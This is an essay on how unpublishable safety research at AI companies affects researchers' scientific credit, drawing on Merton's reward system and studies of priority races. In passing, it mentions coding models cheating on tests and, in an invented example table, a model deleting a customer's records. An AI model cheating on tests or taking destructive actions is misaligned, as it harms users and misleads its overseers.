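# Scientific credit and careers in AI safety work that cannot be published

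## Which AI safety work cannot be published, and why

AI safety work is research and engineering that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems themselves behave badly. Much of it happens at the companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Academic scientists earn a reputation, and with it jobs and funding, mainly by publishing results that other scientists can read and check. A safety researcher at an AI company may do very similar work, but the employer decides whether to publish it. If a result stays internal, the researcher can still earn local credit, which is recognition from colleagues and managers who are allowed to see the work. The researcher loses public credit, which is recognition from the whole research field for work that anyone in it can read.

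Which work goes unpublished, and why, partly determines whether that loss keeps good people from entering safety work, drives them out of it, or changes which problems they choose.

Before a company releases a model, some of its staff test it for dangerous abilities, for example by trying persistently to get it to help make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others train it to refuse such requests and to behave honestly. Others build safeguards such as classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI describes roughly this range of activities in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which AI developers set out their own practices. Staff also investigate incidents in which a model did something it should not have done, and they write risk reports, in which they bring the evidence together and argue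 that the remaining danger is or is not acceptable. Anthropic promises one such report every three to six months in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks.

AI safety work is unpublishable when the employer will not release its results, or will release them only in a form that outsiders cannot judge. For example, a company can announce that a safeguard works but withhold everything a reader would need to check the claim.

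### Reasons for holding work back

Companies withhold safety results because publishing them could reveal commercial secrets, enable misuse, or create legal or reputational risk, or because the results depend on an unreleased model. More than one of these reasons often applies to the same result.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep some safety research secret because it overlaps with product development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to make models do what people want and then made chatbots a profitable product. *On closed door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this case to show how hard it is to separate safety work from capability work. If a company finds a better way to stop its coding model from cheating on tests, the model becomes both safer and more useful as a product,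 and competitors would want to know the method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, though this makes it harder for independent researchers to study the systems.

The risk of misuse is the easiest reason to defend for not publishing safety work. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains the hard steps and the right answers. A full description of a classifier shows an attacker what to get around. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a survey of company papers, counts misuse risk among the good reasons for leaving research unpublished.

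Companies may withhold safety work because of legal or reputational risk. Sometimes the law or a contract forbids disclosure. Anthropic's policy mentions export controls, national security restrictions and obligations to third parties. In other cases, a company is allowed to publish but would be worse off if it did. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that economic incentives may stop companies from publicising findings that could hurt sales or bring regulation, and that releasing records of how deployed systems behave may expose them to lawsuits. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says that developers may not want to disclose the results of stress tests, in which staff try to defeat their own company's safeguards, when the results suggest that the safeguards are weak.

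Companies do not list embarrassment as a reason for withholding work. Anthropic names legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for cutting material from its risk reports, and says the list is not complete. The evidence that concern for reputation also influences these decisions comes from outside analysts and from current and former staff, which makes it harder to weigh.

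Some safety work cannot be published because it depends on an unreleased model. Publishing the result would reveal that the model exists and some of what it can do, and nobody outside could repeat the experiment. This obstacle usually goes away when the model is released. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). But some models may never be released. In that interview study, 20 researchers gave a clear view on what AI companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected the companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected public release. This is a small sample of opinion, but if that half is right, a good deal of safety work will concern systems that no outsider can ever examine.

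However, if Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research and development than any model it has publicly analysed, it has committed to publishing an analysis of those risks within 30 days. High-stakes misalignment means that a model works against its developers' intentions where the damage could be severe.

### What happens to the work

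The reason for holding a result back does not settle how much credit its author loses. That depends on what becomes of the result.

If the company never releases a paper, the author gets no public credit for it. Worse, someone elsewhere may find the same thing, publish it and receive priority, which is recognition as the first to make a discovery. If the company only delays the paper, it will come out second if someone else publishes in the meantime. Otherwise the author just loses some months, which is a nuisance for most people but a real problem for someone looking for a job during that time.

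A company may also release a result with the key parts removed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on the protections it uses against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, is a redacted version of an internal document. According to its opening note, the internal version contains more proprietary information, more information that could help attackers, and more preliminary analyses. Readers of such a document can see that somebody did the work, but they have a harder time telling how difficult it was or whether it was right, so they can give little credit for it. Anthropic's own rulebook calls a risk report "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version alone could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

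Some work stays unpublished because nobody wrote it up, even though the company would have allowed it. Writing a paper takes weeks or months, and researchers have the next model to test. They are still better off than the author of a secret result, since they can write the paper later or at least talk about the findings. Outsiders, though, can't tell this work from suppressed work. *On closed door AI safety research* raises the suspicion that companies sometimes hoard safety results for commercial gain, but concludes that the time publication takes and the small size of many improvements probably explain most of what stays unpublished.

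Consider an invented safety researcher who completes five pieces of work in a year.

| Work | Reason for holding it back | Outcome | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test of whether an unannounced model can plan a cyberattack | Unreleased model | Delayed eight months, until the model's launch | A full paper, late |
| A training method that stops the model from cheating on coding tasks | Commercial secrecy | Never released | Nothing |
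| A classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons | Danger of misuse | Released with the key parts removed | A summary saying that it works, without the training data or the known gaps |
| An investigation of how the model came to delete a customer's records | Legal and reputational risk | Never released | Nothing |
| A comparison of monitoring methods, run on freely available models | None | Publishable but never written up | Nothing |

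Her manager has seen five good pieces of work and may promote her for them. Two years later, a professor on a hiring committee reads her publication list and finds one paper and a mention in a company report. If a university group published a similar cyberattack test in the fifth month of the delay, her paper looks like a follow-up to theirs.

The three rows marked "nothing" also differ from one another. She can write up the monitoring comparison on her own time or explain it at a job interview, but she can do neither with the training method. If competitors discover that method, the company may lose its reason for secrecy and let her publish, but by then someone else will have the credit for discovering it first. The investigation of the deleted records might have interested every company that runs similar models, but a lawyer's advice to say nothing about it may never expire.

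### Publication rules at the companies

Publication review is how a company decides whether, when and in what form its researchers may publish. An embargo is a fixed delay before researchers may release a finished paper. The best-known account of both concerns Google DeepMind, which built its reputation on published research.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarised the report as saying that researchers now needed several approvals before publishing and that certain papers had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gives the delay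 as "up to" six months, which would mean that some papers could be published sooner. Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* says the embargo applied to generative AI work that the company considered "strategic" or otherwise sensitive.

Google DeepMind withheld some papers entirely. According to ITdaily, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and comparisons in which Gemini did badly against competitors. Managers also stopped some work on flaws in other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* likewise mentions research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One such paper dealt with vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, according to *Shifting Tides*, a summary on the personal website joshuaberkowitz.us.

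DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed. As Nolan (2026) recalled in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the company said that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. It also said that it publishes work on security flaws under a policy of responsible disclosure, which means telling the maker of a system about a flaw and allowing time to fix it before telling the public. Both sides could be right, since a company can have a sound general policy on security flaws and still stop one paper about its main rival.

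The *Financial Times* story covered generative AI research as a whole and mostly described ordinary commercial caution. It bears on safety mainly through the papers about weak performance and security flaws. Its sources were anonymous, and some had left the company unhappy, but a named researcher had said something similar a month earlier. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he was moving to Anthropic after seven years at Google, where he had studied the security of machine learning systems. He wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his papers through regardless of the rules. He chose not to describe the particular disputes. His account suggests that the same review can affect researchers differently, since a junior researcher is in a much weaker position to ignore the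 rules.

The evidence about OpenAI is more scattered, and it conflicts. *On closed door AI safety research* cites a former employee, Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. In the same essay, a former policy researcher says that approval had come to require more steps, and that it was especially hard to publish a problem without also offering a solution. A former member of the technical staff, however, said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* relays claims by unnamed insiders that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing on the economic harms of AI. That research is closely related to safety work, and if the insiders are right, OpenAI held it back to protect its reputation.

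Anthropic's staff have said that the company leans towards publication, with exceptions. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong thread *I believe Anthropic has said they won't publish capabilities research?*, Chris Olah, one of the founders, said that the company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI development, and has a formal review for difficult cases. *On closed door AI safety research* reports that a senior member of staff said in late 2023 that the policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt the company commercially, though not everything was published. Before he joined, Carlini similarly understood that the company counts safety as research and publishes it, but keeps its work on training better models and designing products private. He also admitted that he had received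 some special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances.

Anthropic's rules for redacting its risk reports are more specific. It commits to disclosing the existence of each redaction in the public version and to trying to explain briefly why it was made. At least 200 employees receive the full text. When a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly, including on whether the redactions were reasonable.

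Promises of this kind vary a good deal between companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' written safety policies on, among other things, how openly they promise to share the results of their model tests. Anthropic scored highest with 77%, while OpenAI scored 64% and Google DeepMind 43%. DeepMind aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical level of ability and posed a material risk to public safety, but did not commit to publishing results. Companies can publish more than they promised, and the grades cover only the promises.

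All three companies publish a lot of safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found 80 relevant papers from them between January 2022 and July 2024. Strauss and colleagues counted 383 up to March 2025, but they also included Meta and Microsoft, covered a longer period and used a broader definition. Recent items on OpenAI's publication list include an account of how it monitors its models for misaligned behaviour.

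Nobody outside the companies knows how much safety work stays internal, because outsiders can roughly count the papers but not the finished results that never became papers. French-Owen's statement that "much" of the work is unpublished is one person's impression of one company. The evidence doesn't support claims that most safety work is secret, or that hardly any is.

### Non-disparagement clauses

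Limits on publication differ from non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise their employer, even on the basis of widely known facts. Publication limits protect information, so they apply even to a researcher who wants to describe a classifier without criticising the company.

Restrictions on criticising an employer are separate from restrictions on publishing research, as a dispute at Google DeepMind in late 2026 shows. Staff in Britain objected to contracts that barred them from criticising the company for life. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause. The dispute had intensified when Sofia Liguori resigned. She was a research engineer who had worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. Her complaint, described in Breese's *The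 Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026), was about Google's cloud contract with Israel and its military work, not a blocked paper. Google then told its British staff that it would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), it had already removed the lifetime ban from new contracts, though employees wanted it removed from old ones too. Neither change makes it easier to get a paper through review.

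Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements or lose their vested equity, which was often most of their pay, as the essay *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* recounts. The company now has a policy on raising concerns, which it says protects employees' right to speak up about AI safety and other matters (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

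Anthropic allows its outside reviewers to publish any criticism of a risk report, or of how the company treated them during the review, but not to reveal confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size. This distinction is harder to maintain when the confidential result is itself the criticism, such as a stress test showing that a safeguard fails. British law protects some disclosures of wrongdoing in the public interest, including by people who have left their jobs, but a researcher would need to check whether disclosing such a result meets the law's conditions.

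## Merton's reward system: priority and public recognition

A researcher whose employer withholds her result from publication keeps her salary, and perhaps her manager's admiration, but she may still feel that she has lost the main reward for the work. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known explanation of why. In his 1957 paper "Priorities in Scientific Discovery", he described the reward system of science, through which scientists receive recognition for original contributions, and with it jobs and resources.

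### Why scientists fight over priority

Merton started from the many quarrels in the history of science over who discovered something first. Isaac Newton fought with Gottfried Leibniz over the calculus and with Robert Hooke over optics and gravitation. In 1846 British and French astronomers fought over who had predicted the position of Neptune. Merton thought that vanity, whether in people generally or in the kind of person who becomes a scientist, explained too little of this. Many of those who fought hard for priority were modest people who avoided other conflicts. Often the discoverers stayed out of the quarrel while friends and colleagues, who had nothing to gain, argued furiously on their behalf. John Couch Adams, the British candidate in the Neptune dispute, took little part in it.

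Bystanders usually become indignant when they believe that someone has broken a rule. Merton therefore looked for the cause in the rules of science, and his argument has four steps:

1. Science exists to extend knowledge, so scientists prize originality above other qualities. Someone who carefully repeats old results does useful work, but not the main thing that the job requires.
2. Scientists can't easily tell on their own whether their work is original and important. Recognition from competent colleagues shows them that it is, so there is more than vanity in wanting it.
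3. Recognition is also the only property that scientists have in their discoveries. The discoverer of a law of nature cannot charge other people for using it or forbid them to use it. What remains, in Merton's words, is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in producing the result.
4. Scientists obtain this property only by giving the discovery away, because colleagues cannot recognise a result that they have not seen.

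If Merton is right, a rival's claim threatens everything a discoverer owns. On the strictest version of the rule, a scientist who loses priority is left with nothing, whereas a farmer who loses a boundary dispute still has most of the field. The argument also explains why a discoverer's friends become furious, since they believe someone is taking what belongs to another person.

Scientists are rewarded for being first, but they are also expected to be humble, acknowledge their predecessors and play down their own part. This modesty does little to stop them caring about priority. Charles Darwin felt the conflict in 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript containing the theory of natural selection, on which Darwin had worked for twenty years without publishing. Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell that he would rather burn his book than have anyone think he had behaved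 badly. He was ashamed of how much he cared about priority. Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker settled the matter by presenting work by both men at the same meeting. They could do this because they already knew about Darwin's unpublished theory and were free to say so.

A safety researcher at an AI company fits Merton's description as far as the third step. She has probably learned to value originality during a doctorate, and she wants to know whether good judges think her work is new. But she is worse off in one respect, because her employer decides whether to give the result away, and so whether she can take the fourth step.

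### The ranking of rewards and its side effects

Merton ranked the forms of scientific recognition. The highest is having an age named after you, as in the Newtonian or Darwinian age. A few other scientists are called the father of a science, and many more have a law, constant or instrument named after them, such as Boyle's law or Planck's constant. Then come the Nobel Prize, lesser medals and membership of academies. Most scientists receive none of these and can realistically hope only that colleagues will read and cite their papers.

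The higher rewards are scarce partly because committees fix their number. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton compared the Nobel Prize with the French Academy, which has only forty seats and therefore never admitted Descartes, Molière, Rousseau or Proust. He said those left out occupied the "41st chair". Similarly, Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, never won a Nobel Prize. Citations have no such limit, but they require a public document.

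The system also tempts scientists to misbehave, because they are expected to be original and most can't be very often. Merton discussed outright fraud, which he considered rare, and the milder practices of trimming and selecting data, which the mathematician Charles Babbage had complained about in 1830. He also discussed plagiarism and the more common fault of wrongly accusing others of it. Some scientists publish as much as they can, since it is easier to produce many papers than important ones. Others give up research altogether. Fear of losing priority also led earlier scientists to use anagrams and sealed notes to register claims before they were ready to disclose them.

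### Common ownership and secrecy

Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described the norm that stops scientists from treating their discoveries as private property and selling them. He called it "communism", meaning the common ownership of findings. Scientists build on what others have done, so their findings belong to the whole community, and the discoverer keeps only the esteem.

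Merton wrote that secrecy "is the antithesis" of the norm of full and open communication, and that recognition depends on publication. His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Scientists admire Cavendish's talent, and perhaps his modesty, but disapprove of his silence. The novelist Aldous Huxley called such a man "selfish and anti-social". Cavendish was not selling anything or protecting anyone, so the disapproval cannot have been about his motives.

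The norm had opponents long before AI companies existed. In a footnote, Merton cites the French scientist René de Réaumur, who published methods of making steel in the eighteenth century. Some people thought it strange of him to reveal such secrets, and Réaumur answered by asking whether discoveries are so completely ours that the public has no right to them. In 1897, in a case about the Bell telephone company, an American court held that an invention is the inventor's absolute property and that the inventor may withhold it from the public. Merton thought the two views were incompatible. Some scientists of his time, including Albert Einstein, took out patents. Merton saw this as a defence, because a scientist who owned the patent could make sure that everyone could use the work.

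An AI company that keeps a training method secret is treating it as private property, while many of its researchers learned at university that scientific findings belong to everyone. The company may still be right to keep the method secret. Merton was describing a community whose discoveries mostly did no harm when published, and his essay predates the bombing of Hiroshima, which he mentions only in a later footnote. Common ownership is harder to defend for a full description of how to get around a biological weapons safeguard than for a method of making steel.

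Communism was one of four norms in Merton's account, and the others also depend on publication to some extent. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it. Organised scepticism requires them to suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence. Disinterestedness requires them not to distort their work for private gain. Merton saw no sign that scientists were more honest than other people, and thought they mostly complied with this norm because fellow experts check their work. He also believed that science was almost free of fraud, which few would claim today, but his reasoning still suggests that scientists have less reason to comply when only their employer can check a result.

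### Multiple discovery

Scientists have more reason to hurry because someone else could usually make the same discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers work on the problem. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Merton later collected 264. He pointed out that the idea of multiple discovery was itself an example, since Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and many others had all noticed it.

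A researcher with an unpublished result should therefore expect somebody else to find the same thing before long. Merton reported that scientists find it very painful to learn that a result that took them years is "only" a second version of someone else's, even when nobody has stolen anything.

Scientists seem to have become calmer about priority. By Merton's count, about nine in ten of the multiple discoveries made before 1700 led to an open dispute over priority, but only a third of those in the first half of the twentieth century did. Scientists may have got used to losing races for priority, which remained common. In the sociologist Warren Hagstrom's 1974 survey, nearly two-thirds had lost at least one.

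### The Matthew effect

Recognition also depends on how famous a scientist already is. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American winners of the Nobel Prize, and many told her that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in St Matthew's Gospel in which people who have much are given more and people who have little lose even that.

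Merton found that when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, readers remember the famous name. When they make the same discovery separately, the famous one usually gets most of the credit. As a young man, one laureate in physics was irritated to see a famous physicist praised for something he had also worked out himself. Later he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Another laureate said that when a young scientist who has published only with well-known people applies for a job, the committee asks how much of the work was really the applicant's.

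The people interviewed had benefited from the effect, which makes their admission more credible, but the interviews cannot show how large the effect is. Merton also thought the effect could be useful, because a famous name may get a good paper read that everyone would otherwise ignore. One study found that any one chemist read only about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals.

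The effect grows over a career because an honoured scientist gets better facilities for further work. Merton cites research by Zuckerman, and by Jonathan and Stephen Cole, in which scientists recognised for early work were more productive later than those who were not. Some of that difference must come from ability, since more able scientists tend to do better throughout their careers. Even so, the system is hardest on people at the start of their careers, who have no reputation to rely on if a paper is never published.

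### What economists and a philosopher added

Merton explained why scientists care about priority, but he said less about why a society would want to reward it. In *Toward a new economics of science*, the economists Dasgupta and David (1994) based their answer on two difficulties with research as a kind of work.

The priority rule helps with two difficulties in rewarding research. The first is that anyone can use knowledge once it is public, so a scientist who sells it has an incentive to keep it secret. The priority rule reverses this incentive by rewarding disclosure with reputation, and it encourages fast disclosure because somebody else may publish first. The second difficulty is that nobody can easily observe how hard a scientist is working. A scientist who has produced nothing for three years may have been idle or may have chosen a very hard problem. An employer who can't tell the difference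 will prefer to pay for results, which other scientists can judge once they are public. Payment by results alone would be very hard on anyone who was unlucky, so universities also pay a steady salary, partly for teaching, and recognition comes on top of it.

The priority rule gives little to the scientist who finishes second, which looks unfair if both worked equally hard. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, restate Dasgupta and David's explanation that once the first paper is out, the second team cannot prove it would have finished without reading that paper. An AI company faces the same problem when it announces that it discovered something two years ago and kept it secret.

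The economists' argument applies differently inside a company, because a manager can read the internal reports, talk to colleagues and watch the work develop. She therefore has less need of public credit to measure effort. The next employer can do none of this and has to rely on what is public. An earlier paper, Dasgupta and David's *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), distinguished scientists, who add to a public stock of knowledge, from technologists, who work for the private income that discoveries bring. A safety researcher at an AI company may do the same kind of work as a scientist but be subject to the rules that govern technologists.

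The philosopher of science Strevens (2003) offered a different reason for the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*. He treats it as a way of dividing researchers among competing projects so that society benefits as much as possible. The rule does this best when a second success adds little to the first, as is common in science. Once somebody has determined a molecule's structure, for example, the world gains much less when somebody else determines it again.

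In an invented example, ten researchers want to solve the same problem and can choose between two methods. The better method has a 61% chance of success if all ten use it and a 60% chance if nine do. The other method has a 20% chance if one person tries it. If one person switches from the better method to the other, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, so society's chance of a solution rises from 61% to 68%.

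The tenth researcher will switch for selfish reasons. If she stays, she can expect a tenth of the credit for a project with a 61% chance of success, which is worth about 6% of the whole prize. If she switches, there is an 8% chance that she succeeds and the others fail, and a 12% chance that both methods succeed. If she is first in half of the cases where both succeed, her total chance of winning the whole prize is 14%. A system that rewarded every success, first or not, would raise this to 20% and so draw too many people into the weaker method, where they would often only repeat what the others had found.

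The researcher can make this calculation only if she knows roughly how many people use each method and how well they are doing. Scientists learn much of this from one another's papers. When several companies keep their work secret, all ten researchers may unknowingly choose the same method, or spend years on one that somebody has already found useless.

### What it costs to lose a race

All of these accounts assume that being first is worth much more than being second. Hill and Stein tested this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Two groups studying the same protein are looking for the same answer, mostly by the same technique, so it is unusually easy to tell when they are racing.

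The data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where journals require scientists to deposit their structures before publication. Scientists usually deposit a structure at about the time they submit the paper, and the archive keeps it hidden until the paper appears, typically two to six months later. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the structure. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which a second team had already deposited its structure when the first team's became public. The second team had finished the work independently but lost the race, or been "scooped". Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

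In one of them, a team at Leiden University collected its data on an enzyme seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure a week earlier and published two months earlier. The two papers described essentially identical structures. Irvine's appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the much less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

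The average race was similar. Losing teams received 21% fewer citations over five years and were about 20% less likely to publish in one of the ten leading journals. They were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish at all than winners, 88% of whom published. The loser received about 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas economists' models often assumed the loser would get nothing.

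Losing papers received fewer citations mostly because of the journals they appeared in. When Hill and Stein compared winners and losers that had both published in ranked journals, the losers had 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after adjusting for journal. Editors seem to care about novelty more than readers do. Papers that came out within a month of each other received about the same number of citations, while losers that followed about eight months later received roughly half as many as the winners. An embargo of several months can therefore lose a team many citations if a rival publishes early in it, though the estimated effect of delay is less certain because teams also choose how long to delay.

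Losing a race also hurt scientists' later work. Over the next five years, their other papers received 20% fewer citations than those of the winners. The gap was 34% for scientists who had started publishing no more than seven years earlier and 16% for more experienced scientists. Newer scientists who lost were also 12% less likely to publish anything else in the life sciences during those five years. After ten years the effects were smaller and the estimates imprecise.

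Winners may have already been better scientists, and Hill and Stein found some differences between the teams. For example, 28% of winning teams came from the fifty top-ranked universities, compared with 22% of losing teams. But adjusting for such differences barely changed the results, and the technical quality of the structures was almost the same. The comparison is about as good as possible without randomly assigning who publishes first.

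The study also measures the Matthew effect. When two teams had similar reputations, the winner received about 55% of the citations. When a well-known team beat an obscure one, its share rose to 65%. An obscure team that beat a well-known one received only 46%, despite being first.

Losing a race for priority did less harm than scientists expected. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had finished a very promising project, and to estimate their chances of losing the race and the consequences if they did.

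| | What scientists expected | All cases in the archive | Cases most like the imagined one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing between submission and publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that the losing paper gets published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

These fears can matter more than the actual harm, because people decide how to work, and perhaps where, based on what they expect. Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, describes a companion study in which Hill and Stein found that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their structures about two months faster than scientists working on less sought-after proteins, but that their structures were of significantly lower quality. This haste is another fault of the reward system, and a long internal review might reduce it.

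The 21% loss is probably the wrong number to use for unpublishable safety work. It is an average over all the losing projects, about 85% of which were still published. Hill and Stein counted the rest as having no citations. Someone whose employer never releases her result has no paper for others to cite, so her share of the public credit is zero rather than 44%. The figure fits delayed papers better, but it may overstate their loss. AI safety research rarely has one right answer in the way that a protein has one shape, so two papers on how to monitor a model may differ enough for readers to need both.

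### Recognition for its own sake, or for the job

Merton mostly wrote as if scientists want recognition because it confirms that they have done well, but they may also want it because it gets them a job. Stephan and Levin (1996) list three traditional incentives in science: the pleasure of solving puzzles, priority and money. The last two are hard to separate, because a scientist with a good reputation earns more and finds funding more easily.

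Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar pressed this point in *Laboratory Life* (1979). Latour had spent about two years observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. He and Woolgar concluded that its scientists treated recognition more as something to invest than as a prize. A scientist uses money to buy equipment, equipment to produce data, and data to write articles. If others read the articles and believe them, the scientist gains credibility, which brings in the next grant. Latour and Woolgar called this the cycle of credibility. On their account, asking whether scientists want recognition or resources makes little sense, because each leads to the other.

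Merton also wrote, in 1968, that recognition can be converted into better facilities, and *The reward system of science* (2017), an overview of his ideas, quotes his definition of recognition as "the giving of symbolic and material rewards". But his account and Latour and Woolgar's lead to different expectations about a researcher in an AI company. If Latour and Woolgar are right, she doesn't need articles to keep the cycle going, because her employer supplies the money and computers directly. Her difficulty comes when she wants to leave and has nothing to show the next laboratory. If Merton is right, she is worse off straight away, however well the company treats her, because the people whose judgement she values most cannot see what she has done.

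Merton cites a study of American psychologists by Kenneth Clark that gives his view some support. The especially productive psychologists were more likely than a comparison group to say that they cared about the opinions of outstanding psychologists elsewhere rather than those of their local colleagues. But the study was a 1950s survey that relied on self-reports, and the leading AI companies now employ many of the outstanding people in their field, so a safety researcher may work in the same company as the people she most wants to impress. Economists have tried to separate the two motives by measuring how much pay scientists will give up for the right to publish, but this is difficult because publishing also improves their career prospects.

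### Ideals and conduct

The other common objection is that real scientists don't behave as Merton said. Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who were studying Moon rocks from the Apollo missions, and published the results in 1974. They often broke Merton's norms and defended doing so. Many judged claims partly by who made them. Some were strongly attached to their own theories, and colleagues counted the most stubborn of them among the group's outstanding scientists. Mitroff argued that each norm has a counter-norm and science needs both. The counter-norm to communism was secrecy. Scientists thought keeping results to themselves for a while protected them against theft and gave them time to make sure they were right.

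Merton knew that scientists could be ruthless. His *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (1968) discusses James Watson's memoir of the race to find the structure of DNA, including Watson's fixation on a champion rival, his open ambition for a Nobel Prize, and his determination to get data from collaborators who were sometimes reluctant and sometimes unaware that they were helping. In Merton's view, people can break a norm without disproving it, and their excuses and other people's anger show that it still has force. That is fair up to a point, but if scientists can regularly break a norm, give good reasons and keep their colleagues' respect, as Mitroff found, the norm is weaker than Merton's 1942 essay suggests.

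Hill and Stein describe structural biologists as unusually secretive, because their data are expensive to produce and easy for competitors to use. In the early days, a small community kept to an honour system and left one another's projects alone, but this broke down as the field grew. The Protein Data Bank, the field's archive, asked scientists for data, pleaded in public and held prize draws. Widespread sharing came only after journals began to require it as a condition of publication, in most cases from the early 1990s. Even now, 80% of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it. The norm of communism was not enough to persuade these scientists to share their data, and they did so when they could not get recognition otherwise. The problem of unpublishable work depends on this part of Merton's theory, the link between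 recognition and publication.

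## What credit a secret result can earn

In Merton's account, scientists share their results publicly in exchange for recognition. A researcher who isn't allowed to publish can't do this, but her work seldom goes entirely unnoticed. Colleagues may know that she solved a problem they had failed to solve for months, and her manager may pay her accordingly. How far this local credit can replace public credit depends on what people use public credit for.

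### The jobs that public credit does

Writers on science often treat credit as something like money. The economist Philip Mirowski describes, and criticizes, the usual view that credit is both an incentive to do good work and a measure of work already done. According to a discussion of authorship from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, funders consider past papers when awarding grants, institutions consider them when promoting people, and scientists rely on them to attract students and collaborators. Public credit motivates researchers, shows that competent strangers have accepted their work, establishes who was first, helps other employers identify good researchers, and directs colleagues to useful results.

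Credit from colleagues can motivate scientists well if the colleagues are experts. If scientists want recognition partly as confirmation that their work is original and sound, a colleague who understands the work can confirm this as well as a stranger can. A large AI company may have dozens of people who can judge a new way of training a model to be honest, but only two who can judge a test of a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, and praise from the same two people probably means less each year.

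Certification is harder in private. A company can find competent reviewers among its own staff, but they usually know the author. They answer to the same managers, they may want the same model released on time, and she may be reviewing their work next month. A company can reduce this problem by choosing reviewers from another team and allowing them to reject what they read. But some organisations divide their staff into need-to-know groups, in which people may see only the secrets their own tasks require. If the division is strict, the only people who may read a result are those who helped produce it. Published work can also be checked for as long as anyone is interested, whereas an internal review usually ends when the project does.

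A dated report in a company's archive can settle who was first within the company. It earns the author no credit outside the company until the company releases it, and even then other scientists have to believe the date.

Local credit is least useful for showing other employers what a researcher can do. A hiring committee can read a published paper. When the work is secret, a former manager can write that someone was the best researcher on the team but can't explain what she did. The new employer has to trust the manager's judgement and honesty, and most references are flattering. Local credit counts for more when people who saw the work have moved to the new employer, or when that employer already knows and respects the person giving the reference.

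Public credit also saves time, because scientists use it to decide which of thousands of papers to read. A company can guide its own staff to useful results with seminars and a good search engine, provided need-to-know rules don't hide most of them. It can't direct people at other companies to a secret result, so they may spend a year rediscovering it. If the result is a safeguard, they may also release a model without it.

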